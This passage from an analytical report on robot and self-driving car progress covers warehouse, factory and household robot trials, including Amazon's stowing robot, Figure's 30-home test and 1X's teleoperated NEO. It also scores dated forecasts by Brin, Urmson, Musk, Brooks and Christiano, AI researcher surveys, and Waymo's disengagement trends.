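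Video of people is cheap to collect, but it doesn't record how hard their fingers press, and a robot's hands and joints differ from theirs. Some skills transfer to robots better than others. In *Project Go-Big*, Figure claims that a robot learned to walk to a named place in a cluttered home entirely from video filmed at human eye level, without any robot demonstrations. Figure still fine-tunes the policy on data for each chore that involves the robot's hands.

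### Stowing items at Amazon

Amazon's warehouse shelves are fabric bookcases with elastic bands across the bins to stop items falling out. People stow new stock in them more than 14 billion times a year. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that had done this job over 500,000 times in one large warehouse.

The teams in Amazon's contests of 2015 to 2017 handled a few dozen products. This warehouse holds more than a million, and the robot has only approximate sizes and weights for them. But Amazon made other parts of the job easier. A person checks each item, rejects unsuitable ones such as liquids, and sets the rest on a conveyor in a stable position. The robot can then choose from up to 32 items and up to 52 bins to find an item that fits a gap, whereas the contest robots had to fetch particular products.

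The hardware also makes the task easier. One machine pulls the elastic bands apart while another holds the item between two small conveyor belts, which feed it into the bin. A thin metal plate pushes neighbouring items aside, so the new item rarely has to touch them.

Human observers checked the outcome of the latest 100,000 attempts:

| Outcome | All attempts | Straight into free space | After pushing other items aside |
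|---|---|---|---|
| Stowed correctly | 85.9% | 90.7% | 66.7% |
| Not stowed, but still in the gripper | 9.3% | 5.7% | 23.7% |
| Dropped, damaged or badly placed | 4.8% | 3.6% | 9.7% |

The failures in the middle row are mild because the robot detects that the item won't go in and sends it back for another try, which wastes up to 20 seconds but needs no human help. If the odds of each outcome stayed the same on every later attempt, the robot would eventually stow 94.7% of all items correctly.

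In most of the serious failures, the item fell on the floor (3.8% of attempts). The robot damaged something in only 0.24%. The bands were a common cause. They failed to open fully in 4.8% of stows, and a trapped band can fling an item back out. The robot continues even when the bands aren't fully open, because 60% of those attempts still succeed. Soft and thin items are also hard to sense. In one case, a soft toy in a plastic bag caught on the edge of the bin, bent downwards and slid off. A book's pages can also fold against a neighbouring item.

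In March 2025 the robots stowed an average of 224 items an hour, while people on the same floor averaged 243. The fastest stowing run by a contest winner, in 2016, was 92 items an hour. The robots can probably stow more than 224 an hour now. In a randomised test on 922 pods, a learned model that predicted which choices would succeed raised the rate from 308 to 326 an hour.

The robot stows an estimated 510 items per hour of human work, roughly twice as many as a person stows by hand. At 224 correct stows an hour and the success rates in the table, it makes about 261 attempts an hour and drops an item roughly every six minutes. If a person needs 30 seconds to deal with each dropped, damaged or badly placed item, that takes about six minutes of work an hour. Each person who feeds the system serves three robots. Together these two jobs take up 0.44 of a worker for every 224 items stowed. The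 estimate leaves out repairs and jams, as well as the fifth of items that Amazon never intended the robot to handle.

Rivière and Denain, drawing on interviews with roboticists, put the reliability of robots deployed in warehouses much higher, above 99% and possibly at 99.9%. Their examples include Vulcan, Amazon's robot for picking items from pods and stowing items in them. But Hudson and colleagues counted a serious failure in nearly one attempt in twenty. The roboticists may have been thinking of easier jobs, such as moving boxes, or may have counted a failure only when the robot needed help. A count of labelled attempts is better evidence than an interview, although this one covers only one job in one warehouse.

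Other warehouse robots handle less variety. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy cardboard boxes, apparently faster than a person can, but an employee has to bring it to the container. In May 2026, a reporter for Understanding AI watched a robot from the Chinese company Galbot take boxes of medicine off a shelf. The robot took about 40 seconds per box, and Galbot had to train it on every new product. The company said newer versions were twice as fast.

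Figure showed a humanoid sorting packages in an uncut, hour-long video. Figure's *Scaling Helix* describes the robot's control policy as approaching human dexterity and speed. Rivière and Denain examined the video and agreed that the robot got over 95% of the packages right, but estimated that it was about four times slower than an average worker.

### Sheet metal at BMW

A factory can make a robot's work more repetitive than a warehouse can, by giving it the same few parts in the same places all day. In 2025 BMW tried this at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where Figure's humanoid robot, Figure 02, picked up sheet-metal parts and positioned them for welding. According to Market Business News, BMW says the robot moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours over ten months and helped build more than 30,000 cars.

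That works out to 72 parts an hour, or one every 50 seconds, and about three parts per car. The hours come to about 29 a week, fewer than a full-time worker's. Amazon wanted its stowing robot to run more than 20 hours a day, seven days a week.

BMW also added safety barriers and partitions to the plant and improved its 5G coverage. Because of the barriers, the pilot is weak evidence about how a humanoid behaves among people.

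The published totals don't show how reliable the robot was. It could have misplaced one part in 100, or about 900 during the pilot, or one in 1,000, or about 90. It could also have needed human intervention once a shift or twenty times. An outsider would need the number of errors, interventions and people looking after the robot to judge whether it saved any work.

Sacra's *figure ai*, a profile written for investors, reports that the pilot exposed reliability problems in the forearm and wrist electronics, which Figure redesigned for its next robot, Figure 03. It also reports that 40 of the new robots have since gone to work at the plant. If so, that is a better sign than the parts total, because a customer who had seen the first robot's failures wanted more robots. BMW's account, as summarised by Market Business News, covers only the earlier robot.

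Humanoids remain a tiny part of factory automation. About five million industrial robots were at work worldwide in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics, and most of them repeat scripted movements. CATL, a Chinese battery maker, has made one of the few other factory claims that include a number. It says its humanoids plug connectors into battery packs at human speed with 99% reliability. This would be impressive if outsiders confirmed it, because the connectors hang on flexible cables, which are hard for robots to control.

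### Towels in commercial laundries

Robots have also begun folding laundry for paying customers, though only the simplest items. Rivière and Denain report that robots from the company DYNA folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and that 99% passed the quality check. The Berkeley robot of 2010 took almost 25 minutes to fold one towel and was never used commercially. The lag from the first demonstration of towel folding to something like routine use in laundries was therefore about 15 years.

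DYNA's policy also folded more than 850 napkins in a 24-hour run without human help, succeeding 99.4% of the time. The company puts the policy's speed at about 60% of a person's. The run averaged about one napkin every 102 seconds, which would mean a person needs about a minute for each, so either the fold was elaborate or the two figures describe different things.

The same review gives lower success rates for ordinary clothes. Physical Intelligence reports 95% on T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans. A laundry can give its robots only towels, but a robot in a family's home has to handle all of these items, including some that are inside out.

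### Homes the robot has not seen

Amazon rebuilt its warehouse around robots, which is not possible in a home. A household robot has to work in rooms it has never entered, and developers now test the leading policies in such rooms.

Physical Intelligence released the robot policy π0.5 in April 2025, after training it partly on recordings from about 104 homes. *Section 6 · what the recipe buys*, an online explanation of the policy, describes the main test, in which the robot had to do chores such as cleaning the kitchen, making the bed and putting the laundry away in three homes that were not in the training data. It completed some chores and recovered from some of its mistakes, whereas earlier policies of this type had achieved almost nothing in an unfamiliar kitchen.

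Rivière and Denain note that π0.5 often failed at the first attempt, but performed almost as well as a version trained in the test homes. If training in a home adds little, most of the remaining failures must have a cause other than unfamiliar surroundings, such as the difficulty of grasping a pillow, and collecting data from more homes would not fix them. The comparison covered only three homes, which is too few to be sure.

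The company's next policy, π0.6, folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. The company says a later policy, π0.7, can follow instructions for several kitchen appliances in rooms it has not seen.

Figure ran a larger test in September 2026. Its chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent a robot into them without any new training. The policy, Helix 2.5, had three chores. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) gives the rules, which Figure fixed in advance:

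| Chore | What counted as success | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy a living room | All 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket | One minute per toy |
| Fold towels | Four corners of each towel within about an inch of one another | Three minutes per towel |
| Make a bed | Pillows and both duvet corners in the top third of the bed, fabric smooth | One minute per pillow and per side of the duvet |

Runs got no credit for partial success and counted as failures if anyone stepped in for safety. For each chore, Figure used the same version of the policy in all 30 homes. These rules are stricter than those of most robot demonstrations.

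Figure's robot completed 237 of 420 trials (56%) in a blind evaluation, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). A version with the same design and the same examples of each chore, but without pretraining on video of people, completed 9% (8.3% according to Леви). Pretraining was the only difference, so it very probably caused the improvement.

The sixfold gain from pretraining is smaller when measured per step. Suppose the living-room chore involved 14 toys and succeeded at the overall rate. By the pⁿ formula, a 9% success rate for the whole chore means failing on about 16% of toys, and a 56% rate means failing on about 4%, so pretraining would have cut the failure rate per toy by a factor of about four. To finish the whole chore 95% of the time, the robot would have to fail on only 0.37% of toys, about an eleventh of the 4% above.

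The 56% is also less precise than it looks. With 420 independent trials, the 95% confidence interval would be 52% to 61%. But trials in the same home share its lighting, floor and furniture. If m is the number of trials per home and ρ the correlation between them, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m averages 14. With ρ at 0.2, a fairly modest value, the factor is 3.6 and the interval widens to 47% to 65%.

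Figure had fine-tuned the policy on all three chores elsewhere, as 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* points out, so only the homes and the objects were new. Having a robot make a bed without ever having practised would be a much harder test of generalisation. Figure also chose the chores, set out the toys, towels and bedding before each trial, and reset the scene afterwards, so the test was demanding but staged. Gulf News lists some of what daily use would add, including children, pets, stairs and hot appliances, and notes that the results are the company's own and have not been peer reviewed.

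Some of Figure's competitors go further and deny that the policy generalises at all, according to 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). That seems too strong if the published trials are accurate, because a policy that had only memorised its training rooms would be unlikely to succeed in half of the trials in 30 new homes. Figure says that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved. If a robot attempted all three chores every day with a 56% chance of success on each, it would complete all three about one day in six.

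Figure also claims to have found a scaling law, a regular relationship between the amount of human video and the quality of the policy. It trained four policies on increasing amounts of its data, the largest eight times the smallest. It then used the results from the smaller amounts to predict the error of the policy trained on the most data, measured on unseen recordings. The prediction was off by 0.54% of the variation across the whole range. This error is an open-loop score, but such scores seem most reliable for comparing versions of a single design, as Figure and Waymo's scaling study both do. However, the success rates cover only two cases, with pretraining and without it, which is too few to estimate how much more data the robot would need to reach 95%.

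### Chores set by an outsider

Developers who choose the chores their robots are tested on can leave out the ones the robots do badly. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson, who had worked at Google's X, published a list of 15 chores that he thought would be hard for even the best robots. An eight-year-old could do most of the chores, which included opening doors, making a peanut butter sandwich and peeling an orange.

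Physical Intelligence demonstrated ten of them within three and a half months, much sooner than Holson had expected. Its robot succeeded in about 52% of attempts and took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all the chores. The company had trained it on each chore separately.

Physical Intelligence did not choose the list of chores, but it supplied the robot, practised the chores and counted its own successes. In RoboArena, the evaluators control the scoring as well as the tasks. Physical Intelligence and Figure, using different robots, both had success rates just above 50%. Physical Intelligence's robot did fiddly chores it had practised intensively, while Figure's did simpler ones in rooms it had never seen. The rates therefore can't be used to compare the robots' skill, but both are far below what a customer would accept.

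In January 2026, Holson published a harder list of tasks, including making a bed, hammering a nail, catching an egg without breaking it and taking out the rubbish. More than seven months later, Understanding AI found no announced solution to any of them. Figure's robot has made beds since then, under rules that Figure set itself.

Rivière and Denain found that two robots had each done part of the job of taking out the rubbish. Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, had picked up a bag and dropped it into a bin in a training warehouse. A wheeled robot from Loki Robotics had carried a bag out of a building by lift, at about a tenth of human speed. Neither had removed a bag from an indoor bin or tied one shut, though an edited video of both robots would appear to show most of the chore.

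### What customers can buy

Vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers are still the only robots that large numbers of households own. The best-known attempt to sell a more versatile robot is NEO, a humanoid from the American-Norwegian company 1X. The company opened pre-orders in October 2025, at $20,000 to buy or $499 a month to rent. It promised to deliver to American customers in 2026 and plans to start selling in other countries in 2027.

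According to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, NEO is meant to do basic chores such as tidying shelves and folding laundry by itself, and to learn other skills over time. 1X has blocked it from cooking for now. For anything the robot can't do, the owner books a session in Expert Mode, in which a 1X employee in the United States operates it with a virtual-reality headset. Lights on the robot's head change colour while the employee is in control. 1X says it blurs people in the operator's view and lets owners close off rooms, which the robot then can't clean.

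In an early trial for journalists, NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing. It almost fell over while closing a dishwasher. A person operated it throughout, so the trial doesn't show how well its policy works. Rivière and Denain doubt that NEO was working without an operator in a video of it watering plants. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, admires its hands, which can sense touch and control their force, but thinks reliable autonomy is still missing.

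The share of work that NEO does by itself affects the price as well as privacy. Suppose an operator costs 1X $20 an hour. A $499 monthly subscription would then pay for about 25 hours of operator time, or 50 minutes a day, with nothing left to pay for the robot. The company can afford this for a while because each session also gives it training data, but in the long run NEO has to do most of the chores by itself. Rivière and Denain think a robot that folded laundry and cleaned with more than 90% reliability would find a large market even at around $20,000. NEO already sells for that price, but neither the press trial nor 1X's sales terms provide a success rate to compare with the 90%.

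Loki Robotics has a similar problem, though its cleaning robots work in easier surroundings. The company says they have worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for more than six months, but that people take control remotely in many unusual cases.

1X tells its customers about the human operators. Tesla was less open in October 2024, when its Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests at a launch party. Elon Musk told the audience that the robots would walk among them and that this was not a prerecorded video. He did not mention on stage that people were controlling much of what the robots did, so guests could not tell how little the software was doing.

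### Why acrobatics are a poor guide

The dancing robots are usually not teleoperated. At China's Spring Festival Gala in February 2026, Unitree humanoids performed spins, jumps and backflips in time with human dancers. A year earlier, they had walked stiffly across the stage waving handkerchiefs. Sprinting improved just as quickly. The fastest robot at the 2025 World Humanoid Robot Games took more than 20 seconds to run 100 metres, and in 2026 one finished in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's record, according to The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026).

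These are real achievements of balance and power, but a running robot has to predict little besides its own motion. Its makers know the length and weight of every limb, its sensors measure the angle of every joint, and the track stays flat. Brian Machado, a robotics executive, told Understanding AI that dancing is easier because "the floor doesn't do anything." A simulator can reproduce these conditions well enough for a control policy to train in it for a very long time. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a walking and balancing controller that was trained this way, guided by over 1,000 hours of recorded human movement, and that replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

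A shirt is much harder to predict. When the robot lifts one corner, the rest changes shape, and a sleeve may be hidden or the shirt may be inside out. The robot doesn't know beforehand how heavy or slippery an object is, and the next one will be different. Handling objects also leaves less room for error. Rivière and Denain point out that a robot can be 10 cm off when it crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass. Practice in a simulator helps less because simulators model contact and soft materials poorly.

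Even if robots' sprint times halved in a year, a forecaster would learn almost nothing about when a robot will do the laundry. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) calls generalisation to new settings and objects a bigger challenge than agility or dexterity. Karol Hausman, one of the company's founders, says that people, himself included, are bad at judging which robot feats are impressive, since picking up a drinks can may be harder than a somersault. Theophile Gervet, who led the 2022 study of robots searching for objects in unfamiliar homes and now runs a robotics start-up, thinks that more than 90% of the value of robots depends on solving manipulation.

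## Dated predictions and how they turned out

Executives and researchers have often predicted when self-driving cars would arrive, and most of the famous predictions were too early. When the predicted event did happen, it was usually no more than about three years late, but several promises remain unmet five to eight years after their deadlines. Fewer people have predicted dates for household robots, and most of those dates are still in the future.

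### What companies promised

At Google's headquarters on 25 September 2012, California's governor signed a law allowing tests of self-driving cars on the state's roads. Sergey Brin told the audience that Google employees would try the cars within a year and the public several years after that, as Mountain View Voice (2012) reported. He acknowledged that drivers still had to take over in construction zones and that the cars had driven only about 50,000 miles without a safety-critical intervention, which he said was not good enough.

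In March 2015, Chris Urmson, who ran Google's self-driving car project, said his team was working to bring the technology to market by 2020, according to 9to5Google. That October, a reporter asked him when people might be able to buy a self-driving car, and he indicated about four years. He said of his 12-year-old son, "My goal is for him not to need a driver's license" (Fortune, 2015).

| Forecaster and date | Prediction | Due | Type | Outcome by late 2026 |
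|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brin, September 2012 | People could "count on one hand the number of years" until they could experience the cars | September 2017 | Launch | Waymo opened driverless taxis to the public in 2020 |
| Urmson, March 2015 | The technology on the market | 2020 | Launch | Met, by a taxi service in Phoenix |
| Urmson, October 2015 | A self-driving car for people to buy | 2019 | Sale | Not met |
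| Musk, 2015 | A fully autonomous Tesla | 2018 | Technical | Not met |
| Musk, 2015 | Regulators' approval of that car | 2021 | Approval | Not met |
| Ford, 2017 or earlier | Self-driving technology on the market | 2021 | Launch | Not met |
| Urmson, June 2019 | "Small-scale deployment" of a few hundred or a few thousand vehicles | 2024 | Launch | Met |
| Musk, October 2025 | 500 Tesla taxis in Austin | End of 2025 | Expansion | Musk cut the target in November to about 60 |

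Brin's prediction was more accurate about the technology than about when the public could use it. Waymo ran cars with nobody in the driver's seat in 2017, five years after his speech, but took about three more years to open a service to the public. On the day of the speech, he also said he expected self-driving cars to be commercially available within a decade, which was right if taxi rides count as commercial availability.

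Urmson's two dates from 2015 differ mainly because a taxi company can choose a small operating domain, while a private buyer expects to drive anywhere. He was much more cautious by March 2016, when he told an audience that the wait was "maybe three years, maybe it's thirty years", depending on where they lived, according to The Next Web's *Great Techspectations* (2016). By 2019 he had left Google and co-founded Aurora, a rival developer. Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?* quotes his prediction of small-scale deployment within five years and reports that he expected the cars to take 30 to 50 years to be everywhere. The five-year prediction was about right, since Waymo had services in three cities by the end of 2024 and 1,500 cars by May 2025.

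In 2015, Elon Musk forecast one date for the engineering of self-driving cars and another for their regulatory approval. The columnist Michael Hiltzik notes in *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* that both dates passed without the predicted results. Because the engineering date was also missed, regulators can't be blamed for the whole failure. According to Rodney Brooks, in mid-2026 Tesla's taxis still had a person on board or in a car following close behind.

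Carmakers' predictions were no more accurate. Brooks (2023) recounts in *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* that Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo, their joint self-driving company, after spending $3.6 billion on it, and that Toyota and Mercedes went back to systems that keep a human driver involved. Brooks also lists 20 predictions by major executives, most of them from around 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and none of those has come true, even late, according to Brooks (2026) in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*. He uses a strict definition of self-driving, but Ford's prediction would have failed under a loose one too.

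Plans for the next year are a fairer test of a company that already runs a service. Waymo promised two new cities for 2025 and opened both. It promised five more for 2026, for a total of ten, and was serving 11 by the end of June. Musk also said in 2025 that Tesla's robotaxis would reach six more cities by the end of that year, but Brooks found them operating in none of them. A company's record on its last few deadlines seems a better guide to whether it will meet the next one than the quality of its demonstrations.

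### Brooks's list of 2018

On 1 January 2018, when many people in the industry expected self-driving cars within about four years, Brooks published dated predictions and promised to score them every year until 2050. He labeled most of them "no earlier than" a given year, a few "by" a given year, and some "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050.

In mid-2026, Brooks reviewed his list again in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. He marked several forecasts as correct before they fell due because he thinks the outcome is already settled. Two of these concern robots. He had predicted that before 2028 no robot would give elderly people several kinds of physical help, such as getting them out of bed and washing them, and that no robot would carry a parcel from a van into a house. He has seen no convincing demonstration of either.

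He also predicted that no laboratory would demonstrate a robot able to get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter, before 2026, and that an expensive product would not arrive before 2030. In mid-2026 he still knew of no such demonstration and dismissed the homes in company videos as film sets. Figure's September trials in 30 rented homes weaken his objection about film sets but don't meet his test, because it requires the robot to cope with steps.

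Brooks thinks his forecasts have held up well but were a little too optimistic overall. A "no earlier than" forecast is easy to get right because it fails only if the event comes early, and it is correct even if the event never happens. His list was still useful in 2018, because it contradicted confident people with money at stake and proved closer to the truth. Its "no earlier than" dates give a forecaster a lower limit but no upper limit or probability. His few "by" forecasts are riskier. He expected at least one major city to ban parking and human drivers from a sizeable area by 2031, and he now thinks that forecast is in grave danger.

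In the most aggressive household forecast he mentions, the head of a humanoid robot company expects humanoids to be in 10% of American households by 2030, which would be about 13 million robots. iRobot took more than twenty years to put 55 million cleaning robots in homes, and its first model was far cheaper than a humanoid.

### Whether remote assistance counts

Brooks predicted that no American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. This is either his worst miss or one of his safest predictions, depending on whether cars that people can help remotely count as driverless. At the start of 2025 he wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that looked like the one he had described, eight years ahead of his date, but he refused to count it because of the remote help. He wrote "THIS IS NOT DRIVERLESS" when Cruise admitted that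 its staff had intervened a few per cent of the time.

He has a reasonable case. In 2018, "self-driving car" meant a car that needed no further human control once it had a destination. Waymo's cars still depend on people, including customer agents, remote staff who can tell a car to ignore a broken signal, and gig workers who earn about $20 for closing a door that a passenger left open. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead traffic lights. The cars are meant to treat these as four-way stops, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm. So many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind, and waiting cars blocked junctions until Waymo suspended the service.

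Brooks accepts, however, that the remote staff advise the car and do not steer it from moment to moment. Their help may also take little labour. He cites a belief that the cars need it every few miles, though the companies publish no figure. If they need it every five miles, for 30 seconds each time, Waymo's mid-2026 rate of 4 million miles a week would generate 800,000 requests, or about 6,700 hours of work. Human taxi drivers averaging 15 miles an hour would need about 267,000 hours to cover the same distance. Even on these unfavourable assumptions, Waymo would have replaced more than 97% of the driving labour, although it would also have to pay cleaners and gig workers.

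The verdict on each forecast depends on which definition one adopts:

| Prediction | If remote advice is allowed | If nobody may help the car |
|---|---|---|
| Brin: public experience by 2017 | About three years too early | At least nine years too early |
| Urmson: on the market by 2020 | Right | Nearly six years too early so far |
| Brooks: no limited taxi service in a major city before 2021 | Too late by less than a year | Right |
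| Brooks: no taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest cities before 2028 | Probably right | Almost certainly right |
| Brooks: no taxis with free choice of stops before 2032 | About eight years too late | Right so far |

In his mid-2026 review, Brooks relaxed the definition for the 50-city forecast, which he expects to win either way, but left the 2032 forecast open. If Waymo's service counts for one forecast, it should count for the other. His second objection to counting it for the 2032 forecast is that Waymo chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him off at his door, but that seems a small shortcoming compared with an eight-year error.

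The 50-city forecast is also slightly less safe than he suggests. He reasoned that Waymo would double from five cities to ten in 2026 and could not then quintuple in a year. But by one count it was in 15 metropolitan areas by November, so it would need to slightly more than triple to reach 50. Some of the 100 biggest cities, such as Mesa and Chandler, are suburbs of Phoenix, and counting them separately would bring the total closer to 50. Waymo will probably still fall short, because its freeway rides are suspended.

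### Christiano's lost bets

In early 2016, the AI researcher Paul Christiano bet at even odds that the public would be able to hail self-driving cars in ten American cities by July 2023. He made about a dozen such bets, some of which also required the service to cover more than half of the commutes in each city. Christiano (2023) explains in *Self driving car bets* that he lost because only Phoenix clearly qualified, and only from 2022.

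He had spent 10 to 20 hours on the subject and put the chance at 60%. Seven years seemed a long time to him, and he thought people were too sure that current limitations would last. Nearly everyone he spoke to thought 50% was too high, and the three who worked on self-driving cars told him it seemed crazy. By 2018 his estimate had dropped below 50%.

Looking back, he thinks 30 to 40% would have been right in 2016, because ten cities is a lot and experts know about obstacles they can't easily put into words. But he considers 10% about as unreasonable as 60%. By 2023 the technology and regulations were good enough for some deployment, and the pandemic had delayed the business.

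The outcome alone can't settle which number was best. Suppose someone in 2016 had trusted a 10% forecaster and a 60% forecaster equally. The event failed to happen, which the first thought 90% likely and the second 40% likely. The observer should now give the first forecaster a weight of

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.4) = 69%

That is a modest shift from 50%. The number of bets doesn't affect it, because a dozen bets on the same event are still one piece of evidence about his judgement.

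Christiano concluded that academic benchmark scores had led him to underestimate the "big gap between 'pretty good' and 'actually good enough'". He also resolved to trust sceptical starting assumptions a little more, but not much more, because he thought his other forecasts about AI had erred about equally often in each direction. He doubted that the need for reliability would delay most other work as much as driving, where a rare lapse of attention can kill and nobody can check the work first. The experience made his forecasts for AI in general a little more cautious, but he still gave a 30% chance that by July 2033 AI would have as much economic impact as cheap simulations of human experts.

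When a reader asked for a new forecast in July 2023, Christiano guessed it would take two and a half years, until January 2026, before the public could hail a self-driving car in ten of the 50 largest cities. Almost three years later, he replied that Waymo was serving 11 of them, though he thought a few still had waiting lists. He expected his guess to turn out less than six months off. He concluded that deployment had been faster than most technical people expected in 2016, but slower than he had expected himself.

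### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys avoid having to choose one famous forecaster, but their wording is a problem. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of 352 machine-learning researchers. AI Impacts, a research group, has since repeated the survey with nearly identical questions, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate 2019 survey that included some of the same tasks.

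| Survey | Task | Year by which researchers gave a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Driving a truck | 2027 |
| 2019 | Driving, by autonomous vehicles | 2029 |
| 2019 | Folding laundry | 2029 |
| 2023 | Folding laundry | 2033 at the latest |

None of these dates has passed, so the predictions can't yet be called wrong. In 2016, researchers from different regions roughly agreed on when a truck driver's job could be automated, with median estimates from about ten years among those who had studied in Asia to 13 among those from European universities. Individual estimates for laundry in 2019 varied much more, though only 19 people answered that question. At least one thought robots could almost certainly do laundry already, and at least one thought it would take 15 years to reach a 50% chance.

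*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers took part and each task received around 250 estimates. The survey defined a task as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could build a system for it in less than a year, whether or not it chose to. Whether such a system is on sale therefore doesn't settle whether the task is feasible. Physical Intelligence's results with ordinary clothes suggest that laundry is close to feasible. But the 2016 survey set the standard at professional human performance, and no robot has shown that it can fold a mixed basket as well and as fast as a professional.

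Forecasts also differ by years depending on how the question is asked. In each AI Impacts survey, half the respondents named the year by which machines would have a given probability of being able to do a task, and the other half gave the probability for a given year. In 2023 the first group's answers implied 17 years until machines could outperform people at every task, while the second group's implied 34. Grace and her colleagues average the two. The 2019 figures in the table come only from the first kind of question, so including the second would probably have given later dates.

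Researchers changed their forecasts between the 2022 and 2023 surveys without much new evidence about any single task. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, the expected date moved earlier for 21 and later for 11, and the average shift was one year earlier. Most of these tasks did not involve robots. Researchers still expected it to be 17 years before robots could install the wiring in a new house.

Readers can also mistake what a survey measured. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a regular panel of AI experts called LEAP, originally presented one result as a 23% probability of rapid AI progress. According to a note on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute later reworded it, because the experts had predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that a rapid-progress scenario fitted best, and their average answer was 23%. An expert could be certain that 23% of the panel would choose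 that scenario and still think it unlikely to be the right one.

### The size of the error

Eight of the forecasts above concern cars and have a clear date, so their errors can be compared. An event counts as having happened even if the cars used remote assistance, because under a stricter rule none of the events has happened and the final errors are still unknown.

| Forecast | Years ahead | Years late |
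|---|---|---|
| Urmson 2015, on the market | 5 | 0 |
| Urmson 2019, small-scale deployment | 5 | 0 |
| Christiano 2023, ten cities | 2.5 | Less than 0.5 |
| Brin 2012, public experience | 5 | About 3 |
| Christiano 2016, ten cities | 7 | About 3 |
| Ford, on the market | At least 4 | About 5 so far |
| Urmson 2015, a car to buy | 4 | About 7 so far |
| Musk 2015, a fully autonomous car | 3 | About 8 so far |

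The median error is three years, and it won't change however late the last three predictions turn out to be, because they are already more than three years late. The average error is unknown and could be very large. The event Brin predicted took about 1.6 times as long as he had said, and the first one Christiano predicted took about 1.4 times as long. Dean Pomerleau's estimate of 10 to 20 years, made after the 1995 drive across America, was also too short, since the first public driverless taxis took 25 years.

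Two of the three unmet forecasts were for a car that an ordinary person could own and use anywhere, while all five that came true, on time or late, were for limited services. The delay therefore depends heavily on how much the forecaster promised, and adding a standard three years to every company's date would be a mistake. There is no comparable set of forecasts for household robots. The clearest missed launch there is Laundroid, a laundry-folding machine that never went on sale.

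The selection of these eight forecasts probably exaggerates the usual error, because people quote predictions for being bold. Suppose a hundred forecasters are right on average, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of five years. If a journalist later collects the ten earliest dates, these will be almost nine years too early on average, even though the group had no bias. Timing makes this worse. Until an event happens, the only forecasts that can have fallen due are the ones that were too early, so anyone checking the results in 2019 would have found only failures.

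Many forecasts at the time were cautious. The Fortune article that reported Urmson's four-year timeline also noted that most car executives thought a commercial self-driving car was a decade or more away. They have been right so far about cars that people can buy, but were about five years too pessimistic about taxis. The engineers who told Christiano that his 60% seemed crazy were also right, but they are rarely quoted.

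Some people outside company publicity departments were optimistic too. In Crooked Timber's *Getting it wrong on self-driving vehicles* (2021), a writer admits that the successful desert trials persuaded him that computing had finally come to transport, when engineers had solved only the easiest part of the problem. He also admits to wishful thinking, because he was getting older and had never liked driving. Few forecasters publish such corrections, so it is hard to know how many others made the same mistake.

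Robots have also beaten forecasts. Physical Intelligence demonstrated 10 of the 15 household chores on Benjie Holson's list much sooner than he had expected, but the list gives no date for when robots would do the chores reliably.

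## Whether reliability trends and past lags can be extrapolated

A forecaster can measure how fast a system is improving and extend the trend, instead of relying on a company's target date. The longest public record for self-driving cars comes from California, which from 2014 required companies to report how often their test cars disengaged. Waymo's average distance between disengagements rose 24-fold from 2015 to 2020. A forecast for 2023 that extended this trend would have been wrong by a factor of about nine.

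### Waymo's miles per disengagement

Most of the reports cover a year that ends in November. Waymo (2019) reported its own 2018 rate of one disengagement per 11,017 miles. The 2016 and 2017 rates come from The Robot Report, and the 2020 rate comes from Crowe (2021), *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*. The 2023 rate is from The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024). The 2025 rate comes from state data that the campaign group Consumer Watchdog published in a press release about Nuro, another robotaxi developer. An earlier Consumer Watchdog article gives the 2015 rate. For 2019, *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives the lowest rate of any manufacturer but doesn't name the company. Its 2016 figure is Waymo's, so the 2019 figure presumably is too.

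The usual way to fit steady percentage growth is to draw a straight line through the logarithms:

ln M = a + bt

M is the distance between disengagements, t is the year, and the doubling time is ln 2 / b. The table compares Waymo's reported distances with two such fits, one to the reports up to 2018 and one to those up to 2020.

| Year | Reported miles per disengagement | Fit to 2015–2018 | Fit to 2015–2020 |
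|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,250 | 1,700 | 1,800 |
| 2016 | 5,128 | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| 2017 | 5,596 | 6,200 | 5,600 |
| 2018 | 11,017 | 12,000 | 9,700 |
| 2019 | about 13,200 | 23,000 | 17,000 |
| 2020 | 29,945 | 45,000 | 29,000 |
| 2023 | 17,311 | 330,000 | 150,000 |
| 2025 | 19,234 | 1,200,000 | 470,000 |

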